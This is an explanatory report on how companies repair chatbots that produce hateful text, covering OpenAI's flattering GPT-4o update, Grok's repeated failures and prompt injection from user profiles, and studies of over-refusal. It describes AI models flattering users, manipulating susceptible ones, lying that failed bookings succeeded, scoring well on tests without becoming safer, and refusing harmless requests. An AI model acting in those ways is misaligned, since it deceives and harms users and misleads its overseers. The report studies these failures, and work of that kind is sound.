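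Other experiments give more reason for optimism. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who studied "persona features", also tried to reverse emergent misalignment, the broad hostility that can follow bad training in a narrow area. Further training on a small amount of good data restored the model's behaviour, even when the data was unrelated to the original fault. Vetter and colleagues steered single features in misaligned open models, without retraining, and brought them back to nearly the rates of bad answers they had before becoming misaligned.

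This kind of repair can also work on kinds of failure that nobody reported, because many kinds share one cause. If a model praises Nazis, gives dangerous advice and threatens users because it has adopted a villainous character, restoring the assistant's character should fix all three, even if users reported only one. A failure to recognise a coded insult, or a prejudice against a dialect, has a separate cause and probably needs its own repair. Even a successful repair may only suppress the villainous character, since the model's ability to portray villains seems to come from its initial training and is likely to remain.

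A repair also has to survive later updates, most of which aim to make the chatbot more useful. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The models carried out tasks with simulated software tools, such as updating a patient's medication, and separate models scored the results for safety and helpfulness. Plaut used direct preference optimisation to train the models for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

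persistence = (S₁₂ − S₂) / (S₁ − S₂).

S₁ is the safety score after safety training alone, S₂ is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S₁₂ is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. If S₁ were 2.5, S₂ 1.5 and S₁₂ 2.34, persistence would be 0.84.

The actual average was also 84 percent, and every model kept at least 64 percent. When the order was reversed, only 4 to 11 percent of the helpfulness gains remained on average, so later training can overwrite earlier training. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to do much damage.

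The result is promising, but it does not transfer easily to hateful text, because safety in this experiment mostly meant carrying out legitimate requests carefully. Plaut points out that earlier studies of chat, where safety meant refusing harmful requests, consistently found the opposite. In those studies, further training could undo refusals, and even harmless training data could weaken them. A chatbot's resistance to provocation is closer to those refusals, so a company should expect it to weaken unless tests after each update show otherwise.

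### What a convincing demonstration would contain

None of these studies tests everything that a company would need to show before claiming a lasting fix for hateful output. A convincing demonstration would have these parts:

1. Results from all three tests, before and after the repair, with the output filter on and off. The results with the filter off show whether the model itself has improved.
2. Kinds of abuse, target groups and languages that the company chose before training and left out of it.
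3. Attacks by people who did not help with the repair. They should attack the old and new versions without knowing which is which, in long conversations as well as single messages, and the company should report how long each success took.
4. Judges other than the classifier or reward model used in the training, including people from the groups under attack.
5. Paired messages that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention, to find unequal treatment that no single reply reveals.
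6. Enough replies, to messages like those its users send, to support the claimed failure rate under the 3/n rule.
7. The same tests after each later update, with some of the messages kept secret from the staff who train the model.

Measurements from inside the model could add to this evidence. Wang and colleagues could sometimes tell from their "toxic persona" feature that a training procedure was making a model misaligned before their tests of its answers showed it. A rise in such a feature after an update would be a good reason to test further, but a low reading would not prove that the fault had gone, because a feature can stay inactive until a particular input activates it.

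## New faults caused by corrections

A correction can stop the hateful replies users reported and still leave the chatbot worse than before. In the best-documented case, OpenAI tried to learn more from users' ratings and produced a model that flattered them.

### Rewarding what users like

OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, that flattered people, endorsed their anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

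OpenAI's first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can help a model learn from complaints, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

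Changes that seem harmless when tested separately can cause a fault when combined. Suppose the main reward model gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is (1 − w)m + wu, where m is the main score, u is the users' score and w is the weight on users' ratings. The flattering answer wins when w exceeds one third. If a developer separately tests two changes that each raise w from zero to 20 percent, the frank answer wins both times. Together the changes raise w to 40 percent, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

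OpenAI had some warning from the expert testers who talk to each new model before release. They were mostly concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said the model "felt" slightly off. The results were good in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

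The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of evidence it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery to its release checks and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It would also let problems with a model's personality or honesty block a release, even when the measurements looked good. It planned to let some volunteers try new versions early and to announce even subtle updates, since it had not announced this one.

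GPT-4o's flattery was not hateful, but a chatbot that endorses its users' anger is presumably also more likely to agree with someone who is angry at an ethnic group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for this. The researchers had a small Llama 3 model talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model on these ratings, had it talk to more users, and repeated the process. In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

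All the users in those experiments gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with such users making up only 2 percent of the total. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged harmful behaviour only in them and gave everyone else suitable advice. If it gave harmful encouragement in 90 percent of its conversations with this group, the rate over all conversations would be only 1.8 percent. But 2 percent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time of the GPT-4o update would have been 10 million people.

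Public tests did not reveal the problem. The model trained with users of whom 2 percent were susceptible scored the same as the original on tests of flattery and on RealToxicityPrompts. As a remedy, the researchers mixed in safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data. The therapy model behaved little better, but its test scores improved, so it would have looked safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of booking.

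Real users may behave differently from simulated ones. The researchers also wrote hints of gullibility into many of the user descriptions, although they got the same result without telling the model that these users were gullible. The experiment therefore shows how training on user ratings can change a model, but it doesn't measure how often this has happened in commercial chatbots. Using paid raters carries less of this risk because the model usually has no information about the rater and cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses.

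### Correcting too far

An instruction added to the system prompt applies to every conversation, even though the complaint that led to it usually concerns one reply. In June 2025, an X user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said right-wing political violence in America tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By July 6, xAI had given Grok the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

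That September, the *New York Times* published an analysis of the effects of such changes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters gave Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. This method isolates the effect of instructions well, but it does not measure the effect of whatever xAI changed in the weights or other software over the same months.

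The reporters asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. It avoided the question when given the instructions from May, but named the left when given those from July. By July 11, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. It still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that its answers on social issues had moved further left. So the instructions had changed many answers that nobody had complained about, but not others that Musk presumably disliked.

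After the hateful posts of July 8, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims, and Grok's answers briefly swung sharply to the left. On July 8, Grok answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By July 11, with a new instruction not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two. On July 15, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

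xAI had some reason to restore the line, since by then it had blamed other instructions for the hateful posts. But within ten days it had added, removed and restored the line, which affected answers on many subjects. A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that the slant came mostly from the instructions rather than the weights.

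Google overcorrected in a different way. In February 2024, it paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching it. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image generators, such as producing violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted requests for groups such as football players to produce people of more than one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where variety was wrong, such as those for a particular kind of person or a historical setting. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

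Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, thanked users for their feedback and promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, told staff that some responses had been "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes and evaluations, according to Michigan Public (2024).

A company can catch this kind of error only if it tests cases where the new behaviour would be wrong as well as cases where it is wanted. Meta did something similar when it trained BlenderBot 3x, using evasive safe answers as bad examples in harmless conversations. Google could have checked requests for historical figures, and xAI could have run a fixed set of political questions before and after each edit, as the *Times* did.

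### Blocking harmless speech

Filters and retrained models both learn to recognise hateful text from examples labelled by people, who mark some harmless text as hateful. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) examined how this affects a model by applying four methods of reducing toxic output to GPT-2. One method trained it further on non-toxic text, two steered its choice of words as it wrote, and the fourth generated ten replies and kept the least toxic.

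The researchers measured the damage with perplexity, which is the exponential of a model's average penalty, −log p, per word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in standard English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger correction widened the gap. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on standard English. The other steering method, at its strongest settings, raised that ratio to almost 400.

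Online workers noticed the difference too when they compared the corrected models' continuations of 100 half-tweets, 50 in each dialect, with the original model's. All four methods made the text less toxic but tended to lower its quality, especially for tweets in African American English, where the corrected models often changed the subject.

Toxicity classifiers can learn to flag harmless text from the labels in their training data. Raters who do not know a dialect often mistake it for abuse. Because much real abuse is aimed at minorities, the words for those groups also appear unusually often in toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. OpenAI's early filter made this mistake with "black women". Microsoft's chatbot Zo, the successor to Tay, could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

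Today's chatbots seldom fail so crudely. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None refused more than 2.8 percent of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound unsafe. They refused between 7 and 33 percent of the 1,319 prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench, a newer test. Those figures overstate the problem somewhat, since a model could reasonably refuse some of the prompts.

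Most of Claude Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench came from an input classifier rather than the model. The classifier blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts before the model received them, and the model refused another 6.2 percent. Retraining the model to be less cautious would therefore leave nearly three quarters of the refusals in place.

Models are especially likely to refuse harmless questions about hate. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), they refused an average of 16.3 percent of harmless borderline questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3 percent of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3 percent of those about illegal activities. These refusals could affect a teacher preparing a lesson on Nazi propaganda, or someone who wants to know whether a phrase aimed at them was an insult. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with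 a rank correlation of 0.836 (1 would mean identical rankings).

Chatbots can be far more cautious about subjects that developers consider more dangerous. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts in 55 of 60 attempts, though the test used only 12 different prompts.

Whether a filter blocks too much depends on how a company weighs hateful replies against wrongly blocked harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 antisemitic replies a day and 50,000 harmless ones that mention Jews. A filter that catches 90 percent of the antisemitic replies and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the harmless ones would stop 90 hateful replies and 1,000 harmless ones. A company under public pressure will probably accept that, because a screenshot of a slur can become international news, while a refusal usually annoys one person. The wrongly blocked replies mostly affect Jewish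 users and others with an honest interest in the subject, whom the filter is supposed to help.

### Why retraining one behaviour changes others

A language model computes all its replies from the same weights, so a developer who retrains it to stop one insult also changes, at least slightly, what it writes about everything else.

The size of the side effect follows from how training works. For a reported reply A, the software calculates a gradient, gA, a list of numbers that shows how the penalty on A would change if each weight increased slightly. It then changes the weights by −η·gA, where η is a small step size. If B is some other reply, with gradient gB, the penalty on B changes by about

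−η (gA · gB).

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the sum is positive, the step also improves the model on B, and if it is negative, the step makes the model worse on B.

In a toy model with two weights, suppose gA is (3, 1), gB is (−1, 2) and η is 0.1. One training step lowers the penalty on A by about 0.1 × (9 + 1), or 1.0, and raises the penalty on B by about 0.1 × (3 − 2), or 0.1. A single step does little harm, but a round of training has thousands of steps. The harm is probably greatest when B looks like A but needs a different answer, such as when a user quotes the insult and asks why it is offensive.

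Researchers call the extreme case catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out something the model had learned before. Xu, Pathak and colleagues used this effect on purpose when they trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text to make it forget toxic language. The model also became worse at the minority dialect. After Meta retrained a safety classifier on BlenderBot 3's conversations, the classifier also lost accuracy on an older set of difficult messages.

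*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open Swiss model, documents a much larger side effect. The version with 8 billion weights refused 3.6 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts after training on example answers, and 81.5 percent of the same prompts after later training meant to align it with human values. For the version with 70 billion weights, the rate rose from 2.9 to 67.6 percent. Most of the increase came from direct preference optimisation, the method that Meta's researchers use for urgent patches. The developers caution that some refusals were legitimate and that the trend is more meaningful than the absolute rates.

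### How companies look for regressions

The standard precaution is regression testing, in which a company runs the same tests on the old and new versions and looks for anything that got worse. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, the company runs automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and staff spend time talking to the model. It also runs safety tests that can block a release, and people inside and outside the company try to make its most advanced models misbehave. The last step is an A/B test with a small number of users. In April 2025, the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also measured some other faults, such as deception, but mainly to track its progress.

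Testing more behaviours produces more false alarms. If a company compares two versions on 200 behaviours at the usual 5 percent significance level, about ten will appear to have changed by chance even if nothing has. Staff who get ten false alarms with every update may start to ignore them. The company can retest those ten with fresh prompts, which should leave about one false alarm in every two updates.

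Comparing averages can also hide a large change. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), scripted users revealed their politics in small talk and then asked about abortion. Timoneda scored the answers from 0, for the strongest opposition to abortion, to 10, and counted a refusal as 5. Grok 3 averaged 5.10 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72 in July, which looks like little change.

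When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with the user, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. When Grok 4.3 took a position, its answers to liberals were near the middle of the scale, but its answers to conservatives still leaned towards their views, averaging 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong ones. An outsider cannot tell whether xAI intended this. Timoneda could compare the two models only because the conversations with Grok 3, which is no longer available, had been saved. Grok 4.3 and the five other systems in the study all condemned Nazism, even to users who expressed sympathy for it and pressed for a direct answer.

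### Whether better testing would be enough

Defenders of the practice can argue, with a good deal of truth, that these are failures of testing rather than correction. OpenAI had no release test for flattery and has promised to add one. Testing Gemini on a few dozen historical requests would probably have exposed its fault. The developers of Apertus measured refusals after each stage, so they found the rise and know which stage to change.

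Tests are less likely to catch new faults when they share the bias of the training, as OpenAI's A/B test did. More worryingly, Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that some remedies improved scores on standard tests without making the model safer. They recommend inspecting the model's replies to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which only the developer can do. Even this may miss subtle manipulation, which the models they used as judges sometimes failed to detect.

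Testing also cannot remove the trade-off in setting a filter's cut-off. A stricter cut-off blocks more hateful replies but also more harmless ones, and testing only measures how many of each. A better filter can block more hateful replies and fewer harmless ones, but someone still has to choose the cut-off. If xAI wanted the changes in Grok's political answers, testing would not have prevented them and would only have confirmed that the new instructions were working.

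Most of the unintended damage was therefore avoidable. That is a reason to keep corrections narrow and test them more thoroughly, rather than to stop making them. The remaining problems are disagreements about what the chatbot should do, and they depend on whose complaints the company accepts.

### Who decides which complaints count

Unless a law settles the matter, the company decides. At xAI, Elon Musk's complaints seem to have had a lot of influence. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his concerns, according to New England Public Media (2025). OpenAI gave more weight to the ratings of many users than to the doubts of a few experts, and the results were worse than if it had followed the experts.

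The company is well placed to make the decision because it can read the whole conversation, find the faulty part and act within hours. Someone also has to reject false and hostile reports, and counting votes can't replace judgment, since votes helped produce the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI concluded that it was ultimately responsible for interpreting feedback correctly. Giving the decision to a government has dangers. China's rules on correcting chatbots, for example, cover political dissent as well as ethnic hatred.

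The case against is that a company has its own interests. Satisfied users are good for business, and the people whom a reply demeans may not be users. Even a company that tries to be fair can overlook them if it works from averages. Frik and colleagues cite a study in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 language models, and the average scores concealed the preferences of minority groups. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, but a majority vote could also overlook those preferences. Timoneda adds that a developer can change a system's political behaviour without notice or outside approval.

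The company is still the only party that can handle thousands of complaints quickly, so the better remedy is to make its choices visible. It could publish which kinds of complaint led to a change, what it changed, and how the results differed between groups of users. Timoneda proposes something similar for politics, with figures published for every release to show which users get an answer and how much the answer depends on who is asking. Publication would let users and regulators see that an owner had imposed personal views on a chatbot, though it would not prevent it. The *Times* could trace Grok's shifts because the old system prompts were available to test. If xAI had made the same changes by retraining, reporters would have had no such record.

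## Repeat failures after public repairs

xAI made or promised a repair after nearly all of Grok's public failures in 2025, yet Grok kept failing. Perhaps the repairs did not work. But new versions could also have brought new faults, or more people may have been looking for them. The table lists the best-known cases.

| Date | What Grok did | Cause given | Repair | Next known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
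| February 2025 | Had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee added it alone and code review missed it | xAI removed the instruction | May 2025, after another unapproved change to the prompt |
| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies | An "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt | xAI published its prompts and promised to review changes to them | July 2025, when a software change brought back old instructions |
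| July 8, 2025 | Praised Hitler | The old instructions | xAI removed them and added checks | Days later, for a different reason |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 gave its surname as "MechaHitler" | A web search that found a meme | xAI edited the system prompt | November 2025, probably for a different reason |
| November 2025 | Flattered Musk absurdly | "Adversarial prompting" by users | Many of the replies were deleted | The next month, in images |
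| December 2025–January 2026 | Edited photographs to show people, including minors, in underwear or bikinis | Misuse by users | X limited the editing of pictures of real people | August 2026, for a different reason |
| August 2026 | Repeated a false accusation and a call for murder from users' profiles | "Prompt injection", according to Grok | None reported at the time | |

### Faults that an earlier repair should have prevented

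The February and May failures are the most alike. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said in February that an employee had added the instruction about Musk and Trump on their own initiative. In May, somebody again changed the system prompt without approval. xAI then promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, and that a team would monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

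Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. This time xAI blamed a change to the software that prepares Grok's input, which a review of the prompt alone could have missed. But badly tested instructions had again reached the public, and the faulty change stayed live for 16 hours despite the monitoring xAI had promised in May.

Grok's Holocaust denial also recurred. When users questioned Grok in May 2025 about its output doubting the number of Jews killed, it attributed the output to the unauthorised change and wrote that the error had been corrected. It then falsely wrote that academics still debated the number. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. French authorities investigated, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*.

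The May modification probably doesn't explain a reply that a newer model wrote six months later, so the two cases may have had different causes. Even so, tests of any repair to Grok after May should have included questions about the Holocaust in several languages.

In both July 2025 and August 2026, xAI's software gave Grok text written by strangers, and Grok repeated or endorsed it. xAI said after the July failure that Grok had become "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. In August, the text came from users' profiles. Replaying the posts that triggered the July abuse, as xAI did, is a test Grok can pass even if it is still vulnerable to text from another part of the site.

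It is also possible that xAI fixed the weakness and a later version brought it back. The company released Grok 4.6 on August 12, two days before the first reports about the profiles, though nothing published shows that the new model was responsible.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok attributed the failure to a prompt-injection glitch. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model will read, so that it follows them as if they came from its user or operator. The explanation fits what users did, but a chatbot's account of its own faults is poor evidence. When X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, Grok told users it was because of its comments about Gaza. Musk said the suspension was a "dumb error" and that Grok did not know why it had happened. InternetUA quotes Grok's explanation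 of the 2026 failure but no statement from the company.

### Faults that came with new versions and features

The name "MechaHitler" came from the web, so no change to the July instructions could have stopped Grok 4 from calling itself that. A company therefore has to test how a new model handles stories about its predecessor.

Grok's flattery of Musk became public on November 20, 2025, three days after xAI released Grok 4.1. The chatbot claimed that Musk was fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James and could beat Mike Tyson at boxing. Musk blamed adversarial prompting. That explains many of the later examples, since users competed to invent ridiculous comparisons, but some users had only asked Grok to compare Musk with other celebrities.

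Musk had given much the same explanation in July, when he called Grok "too eager to please and be manipulated" and said this was being addressed. If he was right both times, the July repair had not solved the problem, but if he was wrong in November, the company may have misidentified the cause.

xAI had tried Grok 4.1 on live traffic for two weeks before its release and used the feedback to refine it. Training on feedback can make a model flatter its users, as it did with GPT-4o, but most users have no obvious reason to reward praise of Musk. An instruction or training material about him would explain the replies more simply, but outsiders have not been able to check either.

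Sometimes the abuse is intentional. In July 2025, xAI launched a set of animated companions, including "Bad Rudy", which frequently insulted the user. xAI toned it down after complaints. Because the company already knew how the character behaved, user reports could only show that people liked it less than xAI had expected.

Repairs to Grok's text would not have prevented the sexualised images, which were a failure in another medium. xAI had an early warning in July 2025, when it launched an image and video generator and users immediately got round its safeguards against fake nudes. After the wider scandal that winter, Musk said that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences", according to Masnick and Bode on the blog Techdirt. Several people have sued xAI over the images, and xAI has sued a user.

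Regulators reacted more strongly to the images than to most of Grok's hateful text. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act. Some customers have been more forgiving. After the July 2025 failure, the US General Services Administration, which buys services for federal agencies, dropped a plan to give its staff access to Grok, but a later agreement lets federal agencies use it for unclassified work until March 2027, for 42 cents per agency.

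### Zo and Lee Luda

Two older chatbots show how much depends on whether a repair reaches the cause.

Microsoft launched Zo in December 2016, nine months after withdrawing Tay, and tried to keep it away from politics and religion. In July 2017, a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Zo about healthcare, and it replied that the Qur'an was "very violent". Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had acted to stop them. Microsoft shut Zo down in 2019.

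The reporter had not dictated the remark, so removing Tay's "repeat after me" function would not have prevented it. The remark could have come from the conversations Microsoft used to build Zo. If so, a ban on certain topics would have hidden the problem only when the software detected the topic.

In January 2021, the South Korean company Scatter Lab withdrew Lee Luda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old student, about three weeks after its launch. Luda had told users that it hated lesbians and had made demeaning remarks about Black and disabled people. It chose its replies from a database of private messages between real people, so some of the abuse may have been their exact words. Scatter Lab had collected the messages through its other apps, and South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company for misusing them.

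Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in October 2022, after public trials. The new version used a language model to write its replies instead of picking them from old messages. The company also added software to detect abusive conversations and introduced penalties for users who persisted in them.

The new Luda has not caused a comparable scandal, so it is the best example here of a repair that may have lasted. Scatter Lab took more than a year and replaced the part of the system that had supplied the replies. But the privacy ruling gave the company a strong reason to replace that part even without the hateful remarks. The relaunch also attracted less attention than the original, which had drawn about 750,000 users in three weeks, so some later failures may have gone unnoticed.

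### Why the number of incidents can mislead

The number of failures that become public depends on more than how often a chatbot fails. As a rough model, it is

N × p × q,

where N is the number of replies, p is the share that are harmful, and q is the chance that a harmful reply becomes public. Suppose a repair halves p. If use of the chatbot triples over the same period and journalists and users become twice as likely to publicise a bad reply, the number of incidents changes by a factor of 0.5 × 3 × 2, or 3. The chatbot would have become half as likely to abuse any given user, but its public record would look three times worse.

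This also makes it hard to compare companies. Grok posts many of its replies in public, and its owner is one of the most famous people in the world. Grok's longer record is therefore weak evidence that it fails more often than its competitors.

Counting entries in an incident database can overstate the number of public failures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of harm from AI. Among its entries on Grok, OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) describes a study, and OECD's *xAI Faces Lawsuit Over Unsafe AI Practices and Harmful Content Generation* (2026) describes a former employee's legal claim. Both are relevant to Grok's safety, but neither is a new public failure.

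A short period without publicised failures is weak evidence that a repair worked. If such failures happen at random once every three months on average, the chance of none in six months is e⁻², or about 14 percent, even if the company repairs nothing. For nine months, the chance is 5 percent. The table lists no text failures by Grok for almost nine months between November 2025 and August 2026. That gap might reflect some improvement, but the table includes only widely reported cases, and the image scandal took up much of the attention that winter.

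Failures tend to follow updates rather than occur at random, so the cause of each failure is more informative than the total number. Grok's record supports all three explanations to some extent. The unapproved prompt changes of February and May 2025 point to a weakness that xAI had not repaired, and the failures of July 2025 and August 2026 may also share an unrepaired weakness. The "MechaHitler" surname was a new fault in a new version, and the flattery of Musk probably was too. Closer scrutiny explains many of the sillier examples of flattery, but not the first ones.

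### The ADL's AI Index

Sending the same messages to every chatbot avoids the problem of unequal attention. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six models this way between August and October 2025, soon after xAI's July repair. Grok scored lowest, with 21 out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude scored highest, with 80.

ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) is based on more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics, which researchers grouped into anti-Jewish bias, anti-Zionist bias and extremism. The chats included survey questions, open-ended requests, multi-step conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret. People and AI models judged the replies. The ADL designed the chats to resemble those of ordinary users rather than people trying to provoke a chatbot.

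Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the 'Henry Ford'* mentions 15 tests, which matches the number of combinations of three subject areas and five formats. Grok did very well on survey questions about Jews and Zionism but scored zero on five of the tests. If the ADL divided its chats evenly, each model had about 280 per test. By the 3/n rule, a model that gives no adequate reply in 280 attempts probably gives one less than about 1.1 percent of the time, so Grok's zeros are unlikely to be bad luck.

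The contrast between formats matters to anyone checking a repair. A company that asked Grok only whether it agreed with antisemitic statements would have got reassuring answers. In an earlier ADL study, four models had to rate their agreement with such statements, and Meta objected that people usually ask chatbots open-ended questions, according to Jewish News' *Leading AI tools show antisemitic and anti-Israel bias, ADL finds*. The objection was reasonable, but Grok did worse on open-ended questions.

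The Index mostly measures whether a model recognises hateful claims and argues against them, rather than whether it volunteers them. If a user asks for a summary of an uploaded pamphlet saying that Jews control the banks, a chatbot that summarises it accurately without a warning or counterargument does badly on the Index, even though it has added no abuse of its own. A chatbot that rebuts the pamphlet could still abuse people if its operator gave it a bad enough instruction.

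Some replies were clearly harmful. For instance, when asked for a video script, some models wrote lines blaming economic collapses on "Jewish-controlled central banks". The overall score combines replies like these with milder failures to object, so it doesn't measure how often the models produced hateful output.

The ADL's categories are also disputed. The ADL treats anti-Zionist bias as a form of antisemitism, while Gizmodo points out that anti-Zionism and antisemitism are different. A model could lose points for treating a statement about Zionism as a legitimate political opinion, and people disagree about which statements qualify.

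This dispute cannot explain the gap between Grok and Claude. If the three subject areas counted equally, Grok's scores added up to 63 and Claude's to 240. Without anti-Zionism, Grok's average would be at most 31.5, even if it had scored zero in that area, and Claude's would be at least 70, even if it had scored 100. The ADL has also quarrelled publicly with Musk, though it defended him when critics accused him of making Nazi-style salutes in January 2025. Because of the dispute and these quarrels, a check by another organisation would be useful.

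The Index cannot show whether the July repair helped, because the ADL had not run the same test before it. Even an earlier run might not have settled this. PolitiFact reports that xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, so any change in the score could have come from the new model instead of the repair. The public bot on X also had its own instructions, so a test of ordinary chats may not reflect how it behaved there.

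The Index provides good evidence that Grok was still much worse than its competitors at countering antisemitism in the months after the repair. Grok may have improved since, and the ADL warns that its figures "capture a moment in time". In Timoneda's July 2026 tests, Grok 4.3 condemned Nazism even when users sympathised with it. But condemning Nazism when pressed for an answer is easier than noticing an antisemitic theory in a document, so the two results are not directly comparable.

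### The missing figures

No company is known to have published how often its chatbot wrote hateful text before and after a public repair. OpenAI's researchers have measured rates of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT traffic, so a company could do the same for hateful replies before and after a repair, with the same definition and raters both times.

Outsiders know even less about whether user reports lead to retraining at xAI. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing which usage data it trains on. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a reply that users reported in July 2025 became a training example, good or bad, for a later version of Grok.

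A lawsuit may reveal more. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is now president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in California on June 9, 2026. Kim alleges that xAI fired him for complaining that it neglected safety, particularly in developing Grok. He says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards Kim proposed (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). He says Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on safety.

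These are allegations by someone seeking damages, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. If true, they would help explain why Grok's failures kept recurring, since a company that resists safety testing will find many of its chatbot's faults only after users do.

The complaint, as quoted by Сизов (2026) in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, also says that Kim worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after the "MechaHitler" posts. If so, xAI may have measurements of how Grok behaved after the July repair, and perhaps before it. The court case could make them public, or xAI could publish them.
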